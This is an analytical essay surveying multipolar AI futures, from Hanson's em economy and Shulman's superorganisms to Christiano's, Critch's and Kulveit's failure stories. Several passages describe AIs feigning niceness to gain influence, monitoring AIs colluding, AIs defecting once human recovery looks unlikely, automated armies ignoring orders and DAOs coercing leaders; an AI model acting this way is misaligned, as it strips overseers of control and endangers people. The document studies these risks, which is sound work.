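To make an em, technicians first scan a brain. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes freezing the brain, slicing it, scanning the slices at high resolution and using software to piece the images together. Early scans destroy the original brain. The resulting map shows which cells connect but not how each cell processes a signal, so technicians also need accurate models of every relevant kind of brain cell, and a computer large enough to run the emulation.

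Making an em doesn't require understanding how the brain thinks, just as a person can copy a recording without being able to read music. Hanson infers that people could adjust ems in small ways but not redesign them, so ems would keep human habits and feelings. He also assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. If that were wrong, employers might have little use for ems.

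Copying changes the labor market because a company can duplicate a trained worker in moments. Suppose a job pays $10 an hour and running an em costs $1 an hour. Each extra copy then earns its owner $9 an hour, so the owner and its competitors make more copies. If pay halves whenever the number of workers quadruples, 1,000 workers can become 100,000 before pay falls to $1 and adding another is no longer profitable. If computers run short first, their rent rises until it meets the falling wage, perhaps at $3. In both cases, the em earns roughly what it costs to run. Any human who needs $8 an hour for food and housing loses the job long before pay falls that far.

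In this example, total pay rises from $10,000 to $100,000 an hour, although each worker's pay falls by 90%. Hanson likewise expects wages to make up a larger share of world income, and almost all of that money to go to hardware, energy and cooling.

Most people could refuse to be copied on such terms without changing the outcome, because a few who accept are enough to supply the market. Hanson estimates that pay will fall to at most about four times the cost of running an em once companies have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He calls such wages Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, and points out that most humans before the industrial era lived on them. Ems would not suffer hunger, dirt or illness, though, and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds.

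Much of the work is done by "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when the day is over. A company saves a factor of two or three this way, partly because it doesn't pay for a spur's nights and weekends. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as forgetting a day rather than dying.

The wage argument depends on the number of powers in the world. A government could prevent subsistence wages by limiting copying, but its industries would then lose to those of a neighbor that allowed it. Hanson says that only strong global coordination could keep wages above subsistence, and that it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

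### How fast the economy grows

Today's world economy doubles about every 15 years. Hanson estimates a much shorter doubling time for ems in two ways. First, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he estimates that machine shops and factories need one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and quality to their own. Growth is far slower today because factories can't make workers, who take about two decades to raise and train. Once a worker is a computer running a copied mind, factories can make labor as fast as they make everything else.

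The other estimate extrapolates from history. By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and industry by about 67. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The two methods give similar answers, though two jumps are weak evidence for predicting a third, and the factory estimate assumes that mines and power plants can keep up.

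*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later and slightly more cautious version of the forecast, in which the economy doubles "every few months or faster" after a transition of about a decade. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

Ems can also run faster than humans, but Hanson says this adds little to growth. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so the hardware that runs one em at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 ems at human speed. He expects most ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed and calls them kilo-ems. The table extends his figures to other speeds.

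| Speed relative to a human | An ordinary hour feels like | Greatest distance for natural conversation | A one-month doubling of the economy feels like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 hour | 15,000 km | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 15 km | 83 years |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 15 m | 83,000 years |

Although this growth would look explosive to outside observers, a kilo-em would therefore see the economy grow by less than 1% in each year of its own experience, which is slower than growth today.

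### Cities and clans

The distances in the table come from the speed of light. People find a conversation natural if the delay is shorter than their reaction time, about a tenth of a second. For a kilo-em, reaction time is a ten-thousandth of a second, long enough for light to travel 15 km and back. So ems who want to work together crowd their hardware into a few enormous cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the volume. Most meetings are virtual. A kilo-em that needs a physical body would find one a millimeter tall easiest to control.

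An hour's flight between cities feels like about 40 days to a kilo-em, and the economy doubles in size while goods spend a month at sea. Cities therefore make most things locally.

All the copies of one original person form a clan. Employers want the best worker for each job and can have as many copies as they like, so Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Everybody knows each of these clans by a single name, such as "John". Members of a clan trust each other more than people today trust their families, and the clan borrows money, negotiates pay and takes legal responsibility as a unit. It can also tell a member how earlier copies fared in the same job or with the same kind of partner.

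### Why nobody is in charge

Hanson expects many powers mainly because he thinks progress comes in small steps that spread widely, as he argued in the debate with Yudkowsky. He writes that the story of one AI improving itself in secret and taking over "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". In his account, the em economy doubles many times before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, and by then the world is full of strong competitors.

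Trade also holds the system together, because no clan can earn a living by itself. The em that is best at surgery is probably not the best at accounting, so firms hire from many clans and mix styles of thinking in a team.

Clans and firms also find it hard to act together on a large scale. Clans form coalitions to control a firm or a city, but the coalitions shift and the lobbying is expensive. Clan members favor one another when they hand out jobs or give expert advice, so other ems adopt strict rules against nepotism.

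Some of the plurality comes from Hanson's method, however, because he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Other parts of the book suggest more concentrated power. Em firms are bigger than ours and have larger market shares. Strong rulers can stay in power more easily, because a leader can run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with copies of a trusted person. A few large city-states hold most of the population, and Hanson thinks bigger cities mean fewer small wars but more big ones.

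If we judge by hard power, the clans are probably not the main powers. A clan may have a billion members, but they run on hardware in some city, and whoever controls the electricity there can stop them. The independent powers would then be the city-states, and a world with a handful of those would resemble Europe in 1914 more than an open market.

How many cities get that far depends on how the em era begins. For Hanson, that depends on which of the three technologies is ready last. If it is computers, costs fall gradually, everyone can see ems coming, and many places start at about the same time. If it is cell models, one discovery could suddenly make ems possible on computers that are already cheap, giving a few people an unexpected head start. If cities double in size every month, one that starts three months early would be eight times as large as a later one growing at the same rate.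 Hanson recommends speeding up research on cell models, which would make such a head start less likely.

### Humans on the sidelines

Humans can't earn wages in this economy, so people who live only by their work lose their income, but those who own shares, land or other property can become very rich. Hanson expects human wealth to grow fast while its share of world wealth shrinks. For example, if the economy doubled every month and human investments doubled every six weeks, after a year the investments would be worth about 400 times as much, but the human share of world wealth would have fallen by nine-tenths. He advises readers to own things that don't depend on their wages.

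Ems could take everything humans own, but Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill although they could. In his 2016 review of the book, Scott Alexander explains that rich ems would resist the confiscation of human property because the same law might be used against them. He adds that retired ems, who save money by running slowly, would have much the same interests as humans.

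This protection has to last a long time as ems experience it. Hanson expects the whole era to take a year or two, which is one or two thousand years for a kilo-em, and few human legal systems have protected an idle minority's property for that long. He admits that human outcomes are harder to predict because humans are marginal to the story. Fellow economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that humans get far too little space, and suggested that a writer who was really neutral about whether ems count as people would have given humans half the book.

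Hanson declines to say what comes after the em era, though he allows that it could be other forms of AI. Nine years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Alexander's review that this leaves the story very incomplete. He argued that ems would build true superintelligence while competing fiercely with each other, some of them with altered minds and strange values. He called the scenario gloomy, though he thought humans might keep some resources if at least one superintelligence had decent values and most factions respected the law. Hanson's plurality is therefore stable for a thousand years as ems experience time, but it may not last three calendar years.

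### Shulman's superorganisms

Copies of one person might cooperate far more closely than Hanson allows. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related ems who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

A superorganism of ems could save an em at its most alert, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy before it got tired. It could also try different training on thousands of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Ems who feared deletion would resist this. When wages barely cover the rent, a small advantage decides who survives. If ordinary ems produce $1 an hour and the superorganism's members produce $1.05, the superorganism can bid the rent up to $1.04 an hour, which ordinary ems can't pay.

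Shared aims would matter even more in war. In Shulman's example, each of two powers can destroy the other with a surprise attack, but the attacker will lose 90% of its population when the victim retaliates. Individuals who want to live will not accept a 90% chance of dying. For a superorganism, those deaths would be like routine daily deletions, and if its population doubled every month, it could replace the lost members in about three and a half months.

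Smaller losses from war undermine deterrence. In Fearon's bargaining model, if each side loses 0.1 of the prize by fighting, peace becomes impossible only when striking first raises the chance of winning by more than 0.2. If each side loses only 0.01, an increase of just over 0.02 is enough.

A superorganism could therefore win by conquest, but Shulman also describes a peaceful route to a single power. Two states that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The inspectors would search everywhere for violations and report only in public messages too short to hide codes in easily. Each inspector would then revert to a saved state and forget any secrets it had seen. More superorganisms could join until the arrangement covered the world and became a singleton.

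Hanson's book describes a related device that Shulman could have used. Two parties each put a copy of themselves into a sealed "safe", where one copy tells the other a secret. Only a yes or no comes out, and then both copies end. With a safe, Japan could have convinced the Russians in 1904 that it had a good war plan without revealing it. Safes would deal with Fearon's problem of private information, and joint inspectors would deal with much of the commitment problem. Ems would then have fewer reasons to fight than we do, but also fewer obstacles to forming one government.

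Shulman thinks ems would have good reason to want a singleton. Without one, competition would force every group to make any change to its members' minds that raised output, even one that threatened their sanity or altered the group's values.

### Hanson's answer to Shulman

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that organisms and human organizations share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one. A brain is more unified than a family, for example, and a firm more than a nation. He infers that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies sent to different jobs also learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn into one mind. A superorganism that kept resetting its members to the same saved state would lose that knowledge, and its best all-round em might be worse at each job than a specialist.

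He also thinks property, contracts and trade can deliver most of the same gains. For example, an em can agree before it is copied that its life will end when it can no longer cover its own expenses. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that em organizations would be somewhat larger than ours. He also suggests that the Singularity Institute, which published the paper, was too preoccupied with "making a god to rule us all".

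This argument is persuasive about productivity, and the 1,000 clans of *The Age of Em* fit it well. It works less well for war, because nobody enforces contracts between hostile cities. Hanson grants that coordination brings huge gains in war but doubts that it requires shared values, so a city could win by coordinating through pay and command. The book also accepts much of Shulman's psychology, since spurs who agree to end do most of the work in its economy.

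### Bostrom on why plurality might not last

The chapter on multipolar outcomes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* accepts most of the economics. If machines or ems can do any job, wages fall to the cost of using them, and humans who want an income must own capital or receive charity. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose population in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about two million by the early 1950s.

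He disagrees about what happens next. A world could still have many powers after ems arrive and later end up with one, for example at a second transition, when ems build something much smarter than themselves. Whoever was ahead then might gain the decisive advantage that nobody got the first time. On Hanson's own timetable, the second transition could come within two years of the first, and an economy that doubles every month turns short leads into large ones. Hanson's main reply is again that the new AI would emerge across a large economy instead of in one laboratory.

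Bostrom also considers superorganisms, citing Shulman, and a treaty that would unite the remaining powers. A treaty would save the powers what they spend on arms, and more capable minds might find it easier to verify each other's promises. Bostrom discusses obstacles to each route, and none makes a singleton inevitable. But because of these routes, the number of powers just after the first ems appear is a poor guide to the number a few years later.

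### Whom the economy serves

In his review, Scott Alexander asks whether anybody would still benefit from all this growth. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and its customers are now companies that move raw materials around. Every step makes economic sense. If the whole economy changes in the same way, it can grow forever with no people in it.

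Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy and places the age of em partway there. Hanson expects employers to be able to adjust em minds. Alexander thinks employers would soon give every worker the equivalent of a perfect stimulant and control its sense of reward, so that workers never want to think about anything except their task. He sees almost no interesting difference between that and having nobody there at all. Bostrom had imagined something similar in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where copied minds hand over one mental function after another to efficient software until nothing conscious is left.

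In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful human nature is. Breaks make people more productive whether or not they want them. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and love and friendship help people build alliances at work. These habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so employers would do better to adapt them than to throw them out. Hanson adds that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist, is the kind of person an em economy would copy, "pretty much just as he is".

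Hanson acknowledges that the reply applies mainly to the early part of the era, and he offers no long-term assurances. How much of human nature survives depends on how long it remains economically useful, since no one in this world has the authority to protect a trait that no longer is.

### The case against a world government

A world government is one of the few things that could have that authority. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses world government, strong global coordination, and technologies that favor defense as ways for humanity to choose its future instead of leaving it to competition.

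Hanson thinks global governance could be worse than the problems it is meant to solve. In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, he concedes that it can prevent wars between states and deal with problems such as climate change. But he argues that one bad decision by a world government could destroy everybody, and that a totalitarian one would face no outside enemy that might help remove it.

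Hanson then adds the danger in the title, which is rot. Large software systems become tangled and hard to change until their owners replace them. Legal codes grow more complex, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Industries with many competing firms innovate much more than those with very few. The common remedy for rot is replacement from outside, but a world government would have no outside rival to replace it. Hanson leaves open whether a very simple, modular form of global governance could avoid this problem.

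In an older post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected that the world would probably try a stronger world government soon and regret it. He thought it would promise too much and inspire little loyalty, because nations often unite against outside threats and a world government would have none. He advised supporters to improve the machinery of government first. Collapse and lock-in are opposing dangers, since a government that collapses in disgrace has not locked itself in, but Hanson's argument needs only one of them to be likely.

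Bostrom shares this worry that a singleton could go wrong. The disagreement is over whether competition would correct the mistakes that matter, because it would remove an inefficient government but in Alexander's story it also removes the people.

### Hanson and brain emulation today

Hanson still speaks about the book, as in the recorded talk *The Age of EM* (Foresight Institute, 2026), but he now writes mostly about culture. In The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), he discusses falling fertility and describes today's single world culture as a historical anomaly. He worries about "cultural drift", in which societies keep changing their customs but too few separate cultures are left for competition to weed out the harmful changes. This resembles his worry about world government, except that cultural drift can happen without anyone seizing power. In October 2026 he warned that civilizations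 may keep rising and falling unless we find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. The title of his September 2026 post, "Don't Other AIs", fits his plea in the book that readers try to see the future from its inhabitants' point of view before disowning them.

Brain emulation has moved slowly. In 2016, Alexander reported that researchers were struggling to simulate even a tiny worm and that a $1.3 billion attempt to model a small part of a rat's brain had failed. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and running an emulation would require models of its cells as well as a wiring diagram. AI that isn't copied from a brain has advanced much faster, whereas Hanson assumed emulation would come first. His wage argument still holds, since it requires only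 workers that a company can copy cheaply. His reasons for expecting those workers to have human feelings and respect human property are harder to apply to this kind of AI.

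## Competition with no one in charge: multipolar failure stories

Ems would at least start out as copies of people. If other kinds of AI did the ems' work instead, many firms and governments could still compete while humans controlled nothing. Writers on AI risk call this a multipolar failure, a catastrophe caused by competition among many AIs and institutions, without any single AI seizing power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI disasters by their features, lists the gradual version as unintentional and "multi-agent" because no single agent causes it and no single event defines it.

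### Getting what you can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) has two parts, and the first doesn't require an AI that seeks power. Trial and error works well for goals we can measure quickly. A campaign can test a thousand messages to find which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the answer in time to learn from it. Machine learning therefore makes it much easier to persuade Bob, but does far less to improve his judgment.

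Institutions then gradually come to optimize for whatever they measure. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to do some good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have. For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the system gets more complicated, they also need AI and trial and error to find the fixes, and that process again optimizes for something easy to measure.

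In Christiano's scenario, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people are getting richer, and lobbyists and corrupt officials were bending institutions long before AI. He expects that some states might slow down, but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. By the time civilization spreads to the stars, today's human values are one of many forces shaping it, and a weak one.

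In this ending, power remains spread across millions of AIs that pursue simple goals, with none in command. The leading states could probably stop the decline if they acted together early enough. But their leaders would have to recognize the problem from the reports of institutions that had become very good at appearing successful.

### A breakdown that nobody plans

In the second part, some AIs also seek influence for their own ends. Training searches through a huge number of possible AIs and keeps the ones that score well. An influence-seeking AI would score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such AIs, but he finds it very plausible that it would produce them by default. Giving more responsibility to AIs that seem nice gives influence-seeking AIs a reason to seem nice. Once AIs help check other AIs,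 the ones doing the checking may be seeking influence too.

These AIs behave well as long as humans could recover from a revolt. Suppose an AI expects one unit of influence if it keeps behaving. Misbehaving would get it three units if humans never regain control and none if they do. It gains by misbehaving once the chance of a human recovery falls below two-thirds. A war or a serious cyberattack that cut the chance from 90% to 50% would therefore make misbehaving the better choice for every AI in this position at once, even if they had never communicated.

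Christiano describes a correlated automation failure, in which a few systems go wrong after a local shock. This makes the shock worse and pushes other systems into conditions their training never covered. Frightened people also make mistakes. In a quiet version, generals one day give an order and find that their automated army ignores it.

Several powerful AIs are left afterwards, and humans can't get rid of them, but the AIs may not stay separate. A commenter on the post argued that AIs can avoid the coordination costs that limit human companies, for instance by merging their goals. A country that let one AI run its whole economy would then have an advantage over countries that forbade such mergers, and that AI might eventually overpower everyone. Christiano accepted that this could make the danger worse without changing the broad outline. He also thinks that in a fast enough takeoff the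 same problems would arise inside one laboratory, which would bring the story closer to those with a single winner.

Another commenter complained that the post's wording made readers imagine a future without robot armies. A summary in Vox had taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. The commenter argued that influence also includes hard power, because by this stage every effective army is robotic. The AIs can take what they want by force, and humans couldn't win even if they united.

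Preventing the breakdown could be very expensive, because people would have to reduce their dependence on automation before a crisis. If they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that persuaded them to act.

### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) sets the failure in ordinary business. Competing technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make faster and better deals while the rest fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes including the chief executive's job.

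The most automated firms, in fields such as materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing, trade more and more with one another until together they can supply everything they need. Critch calls them the production web. They replace their human workers, who get generous retirement packages, and adopt digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace what they do. An antitrust case would be hard to bring anyway, because it would depend on showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

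By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals don't include human survival, the factories are well defended and people can't live without them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story in versions that differ in their details but end the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

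Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends toward the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can even be easier than persuading one member. Shutting down one company or fixing one AI would leave room for a competitor to do the same thing. Critch thinks people need to reduce the competitive pressure and also give each AI strong preferences against harming humanity.

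One reader replied that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. Either would slow automation and give governments more time, but firms would still gain by automating.

The fastest version reaches the point of no return in less than two years. A company releases software for running decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are businesses run by code. Within five months, DAOs have deals with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with DAOs. One DAO buys up real estate, builds free homes, and gives free cars and yachts to homeowners who might object. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear-armed state to disarm, in part through visits by armed drones to some of the leaders.

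Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. One DAO is expanding faster than the others, but the three divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors to avoid a conflict.

Critch's story ends with three nonhuman powers. The DAOs don't build a shared successor to enforce their deal, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do, and each fortifies its sector in case of war. It's still possible that only one power would remain at some point after humans went extinct.

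Governments might stop the web early by agreeing on common rules. In the version with automated banks, they wait until a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

### Would aligned AIs bargain their way out?

Christiano challenged this story in the comments, asking why shareholders would end up without oxygen if each company's AI did what they wanted. He argued that an aligned AI that could secure electricity for its factories could put the same effort into securing air for its owners. It could also warn the board of the likely outcome and ask for help preventing it. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, made a similar objection and added that people with one aligned AI could ask it to work out how AIs should cooperate.

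Critch answered that the board has stopped listening. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act alone. The chief executive may warn the board that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the board cared about, about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing would be left after a million. This calculation assumes that errors build up and nobody corrects them.

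For Christiano, an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. He also doubted that caring for humans would put a company at much of a disadvantage. In the simplest model, a fortune grows at a rate proportional to the share of its income that it reinvests. If the economy reinvests a share S and one owner reinvests s, then by the time the economy has grown G-fold, the owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

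G^(s/S − 1)

The table uses an economy that reinvests 99% of its income and grows 10,000-fold.

| Share of income the owner reinvests | Portion of original economic share kept | Growth in the owner's wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 69% | about 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | about 4,300-fold |
| 80% | 17% | about 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 1% | about 100-fold |

For the 95% case, Christiano estimated that the owner would lose about half of their share, but the formula gives a loss of a little under a third. Keeping humans alive and comfortable would also take a smaller part of the owner's income as the economy grew. But the argument holds only if owners keep their property. Christiano thought war or a race for territory in space was more likely than slow growth to cause harm.

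Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny but worried about the early years. In his example, two cultures both care about human values, but a group inside one of them cares only about production. That culture grows faster, so the other copies the group's methods to keep up. The production-minded groups on both sides then work well together because they want the same thing. Critch drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with unified values may outcompete mixed ones.

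Christiano asked why American and Chinese firms making widgets would cooperate better than the two countries would. An American firm that gave its secrets to a Chinese competitor would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but this doesn't explain why their owners would get none of the benefit.

Carl Shulman, who wrote the paper on em superorganisms, thought governments would step in. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output. So few powers could feasibly bargain with one another, and together they could force a slowdown. Their leaders would have strong reason to do so if honest AI advisers told them that they and everyone else were about to die.

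Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by one power at no more than about 3%. Shulman thought even fairly good alignment would remove most of the danger, but accepted that rogue software might come from several companies or countries.

A third person offered a military example based on another of Critch's stories, in which automated defenses start a war by mistake. AIs that mostly do what their governments want promise instant retaliation, wrongly believe this is safe, and in good faith persuade their leaders that it is. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to AIs so bad at predicting the outcome. The reply was that leaders might trust the AIs because the AIs were better than people at so many other things.

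Christiano's argument about the ending is stronger, because Critch never shows how owners with obedient AIs would lose everything. Christiano and Shulman still give competition a large role. Shulman called it the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AIs enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a reason to worry even if each AI follows its instructions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they can't run without people. Voting and boycotts help too, but their force also depends on people being needed. If AI can replace people everywhere, that protection disappears, and nobody knows how much it mattered because no society has ever been without it.

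In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy things mainly because they are paid to work. If AI does the work, their income stops unless they own capital or governments redistribute the proceeds. Firms may stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, so human skills decline before the AI is ready. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early pay rises could be misleading.

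Culture has depended on people to spread it. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them, but AIs could keep one going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models behave the same way.

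States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil money tend to listen less to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. It could also use AI to replace soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and use surveillance to stop protests before they began. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AIs to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

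Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. A remedy for one loss can also worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income, it makes up for lost wages but gains power over people who can no longer support themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people now depend on the state to keep acting in their interest while they lose influence over it.

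They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. An owner in the last row of the table is 100 times richer but has lost 99% of their share of the economy, which is relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AIs bid up land and energy prices so much that people can't afford food, even though entertainment is nearly free.

Kulveit and colleagues don't say how many powers are left. Competition between countries helps push governments to automate, and nothing in the argument ends it. The most likely result is several AI-run states, none of which takes orders from its population. A ruler who kept personal control of an automated army could still be a power, as in the coup scenarios, but Kulveit and colleagues worry more that nobody would have such control.

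"Gradual Disempowerment" says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. It suggests tracking how many major company decisions AIs make, limiting how much influence AIs can gather, and strengthening human control of institutions, among other measures. It argues that aligning individual AIs isn't enough, because each AI could do its own job correctly while the whole system drifted. Christiano's question applies here too. If people had truly aligned AIs, some of them could warn people about the drift and help them organize against it. That would be most useful while governments still needed their citizens.

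### Alexander's gardener

Scott Alexander had already concluded in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* that only a single power could end this kind of competition. Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everybody in it hates it. He imagines a country where nobody wants the rules, but everyone follows them because it isn't safe to be the first to break them. The rules require people to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to kill anyone who refuses, speaks out, or fails to enforce the rules.

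His more realistic cases include arms races, fish farmers who pollute the lake they share, and a garment maker who would like to pay workers more but would lose customers to cheaper rivals. In each case, competitors want the same thing, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. The others have to do the same or drop out. Those who remain end up about as competitive with each other as before, but without the thing they gave up.

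Alexander lists four restraints that have kept this from destroying everything people care about, and expects technology to weaken them:

- Spare resources let people spend time on things that don't help them compete. Minds that can copy themselves could use up any surplus.
- Physical limits protect even slaves to some extent, since exhausted people work badly. Robots don't have the same needs.
- Companies have to satisfy customers and workers, and politicians have to satisfy voters. A coffee plantation with robot pickers no longer has to offer jobs that anyone would take.
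- Coordination can change everyone's incentives, as when a government bans pollution. It works only while the people enforcing the rules have more force than those breaking them, and a superintelligence could have more than everyone else combined.

A single well-run country can't escape competition by closing its borders, because less scrupulous countries will outcompete or conquer it. Alexander therefore wants what he calls a Gardener over the entire universe, a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. This is a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Alexander accepts that central control could produce a dictator like Stalin.

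Alexander's hope for a benevolent AI depends on a fast takeoff. He thinks one AI might improve so quickly that no rival could catch up, but that humanity would be doomed if several did so at once. The same speed makes a misaligned AI so dangerous in the single-winner stories.

He also compares the Gardener to an absolute monarch, who has won every competition and can ignore competitive pressure. Commenters objected that real monarchs have to keep generals and officials happy to stay in power. That objection holds for kings but is weaker for an AI that commands its own machines, because it would not need supporters. This also means nobody could correct the AI if its values turned out to be slightly wrong.

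Alexander's reasoning does not strictly require rule by a machine. He describes government as agreements plus a way of enforcing them, and a treaty between several states could provide both if inspections worked.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the blog Nintil, considers the essay too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are completely selfish. The post argues that niceness would win if people were only 95% selfish. Generosity at that level can survive if the disadvantage it brings shrinks as people get richer, but not if the disadvantage stays the same forever. In Christiano's example, an owner who spends 5% of their income on other things still keeps about two-thirds of their share after enormous growth. In one of Alexander's cases, rats fill an island until there isn't enough food. A group of rats that raised 5% fewer surviving young in each generation would fall to less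 than 1% of its original share after 100 generations.

Writers on AI still use the name Moloch. El and Zou titled a paper "Moloch's bargain", and Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects it to the races to the bottom in Alexander's essay.

### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026, the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticized gradual scenarios for leaving out the people who would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) focuses on Kulveit and colleagues and on a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption slowly weaken society until it collapses. Both describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but Jedlička argues that neither includes feedback that would slow it down, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

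He bases this on how people have treated earlier technologies. He borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which inventors may open a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their vote might organize long before it could. Jedlička calls a sudden upheaval of this kind a "social singularity", because it comes from the expectation of superhuman AI and could happen even if the technology never arrived.

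This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline but a weaker reason to expect a good ending, and Jedlička doesn't claim that conflict would produce one. He says developments might branch, reverse or jump, and countries might go in different directions. If one country's protesters stopped AI while its rival carried on, Christiano's warning about falling behind would apply. Unrest could also lead a frightened government to automate its police sooner.

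Whether people can resist depends mostly on timing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that can predict and prevent protest, but it reaches that point late in their story. While governments still need workers and soldiers, a general strike or a mutiny can force them to change course. People would therefore have to rebel while AI was still making most of them richer. The bank example suggests that they might, since fear of a future loss can lead people to act before they have lost anything.

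### Competition in the CFG scenarios

*The future of AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. In one scenario, protests come too late to reverse the damage.

In the "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls in 2026 because developers run out of good data and investors lose interest. That assumption has already proved wrong, since Amodei reported in September 2026 that progress had become much faster. The "Decentralised mayhem" ending is still useful as a story about competition because it begins with a breakthrough that ends the stall.

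In mid-2027, a company called FrontierAI builds an AI agent that can work reliably for long periods. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn its methods. Four months later OmniAI, which usually lets anyone download its models, has an equally good agent. The company worries about misuse, so it releases the model with protections against harmful retraining and without the software that makes it a reliable agent. Volunteers quickly write replacement software. In December, a research group breaks the protections, and uncensored copies spread online.

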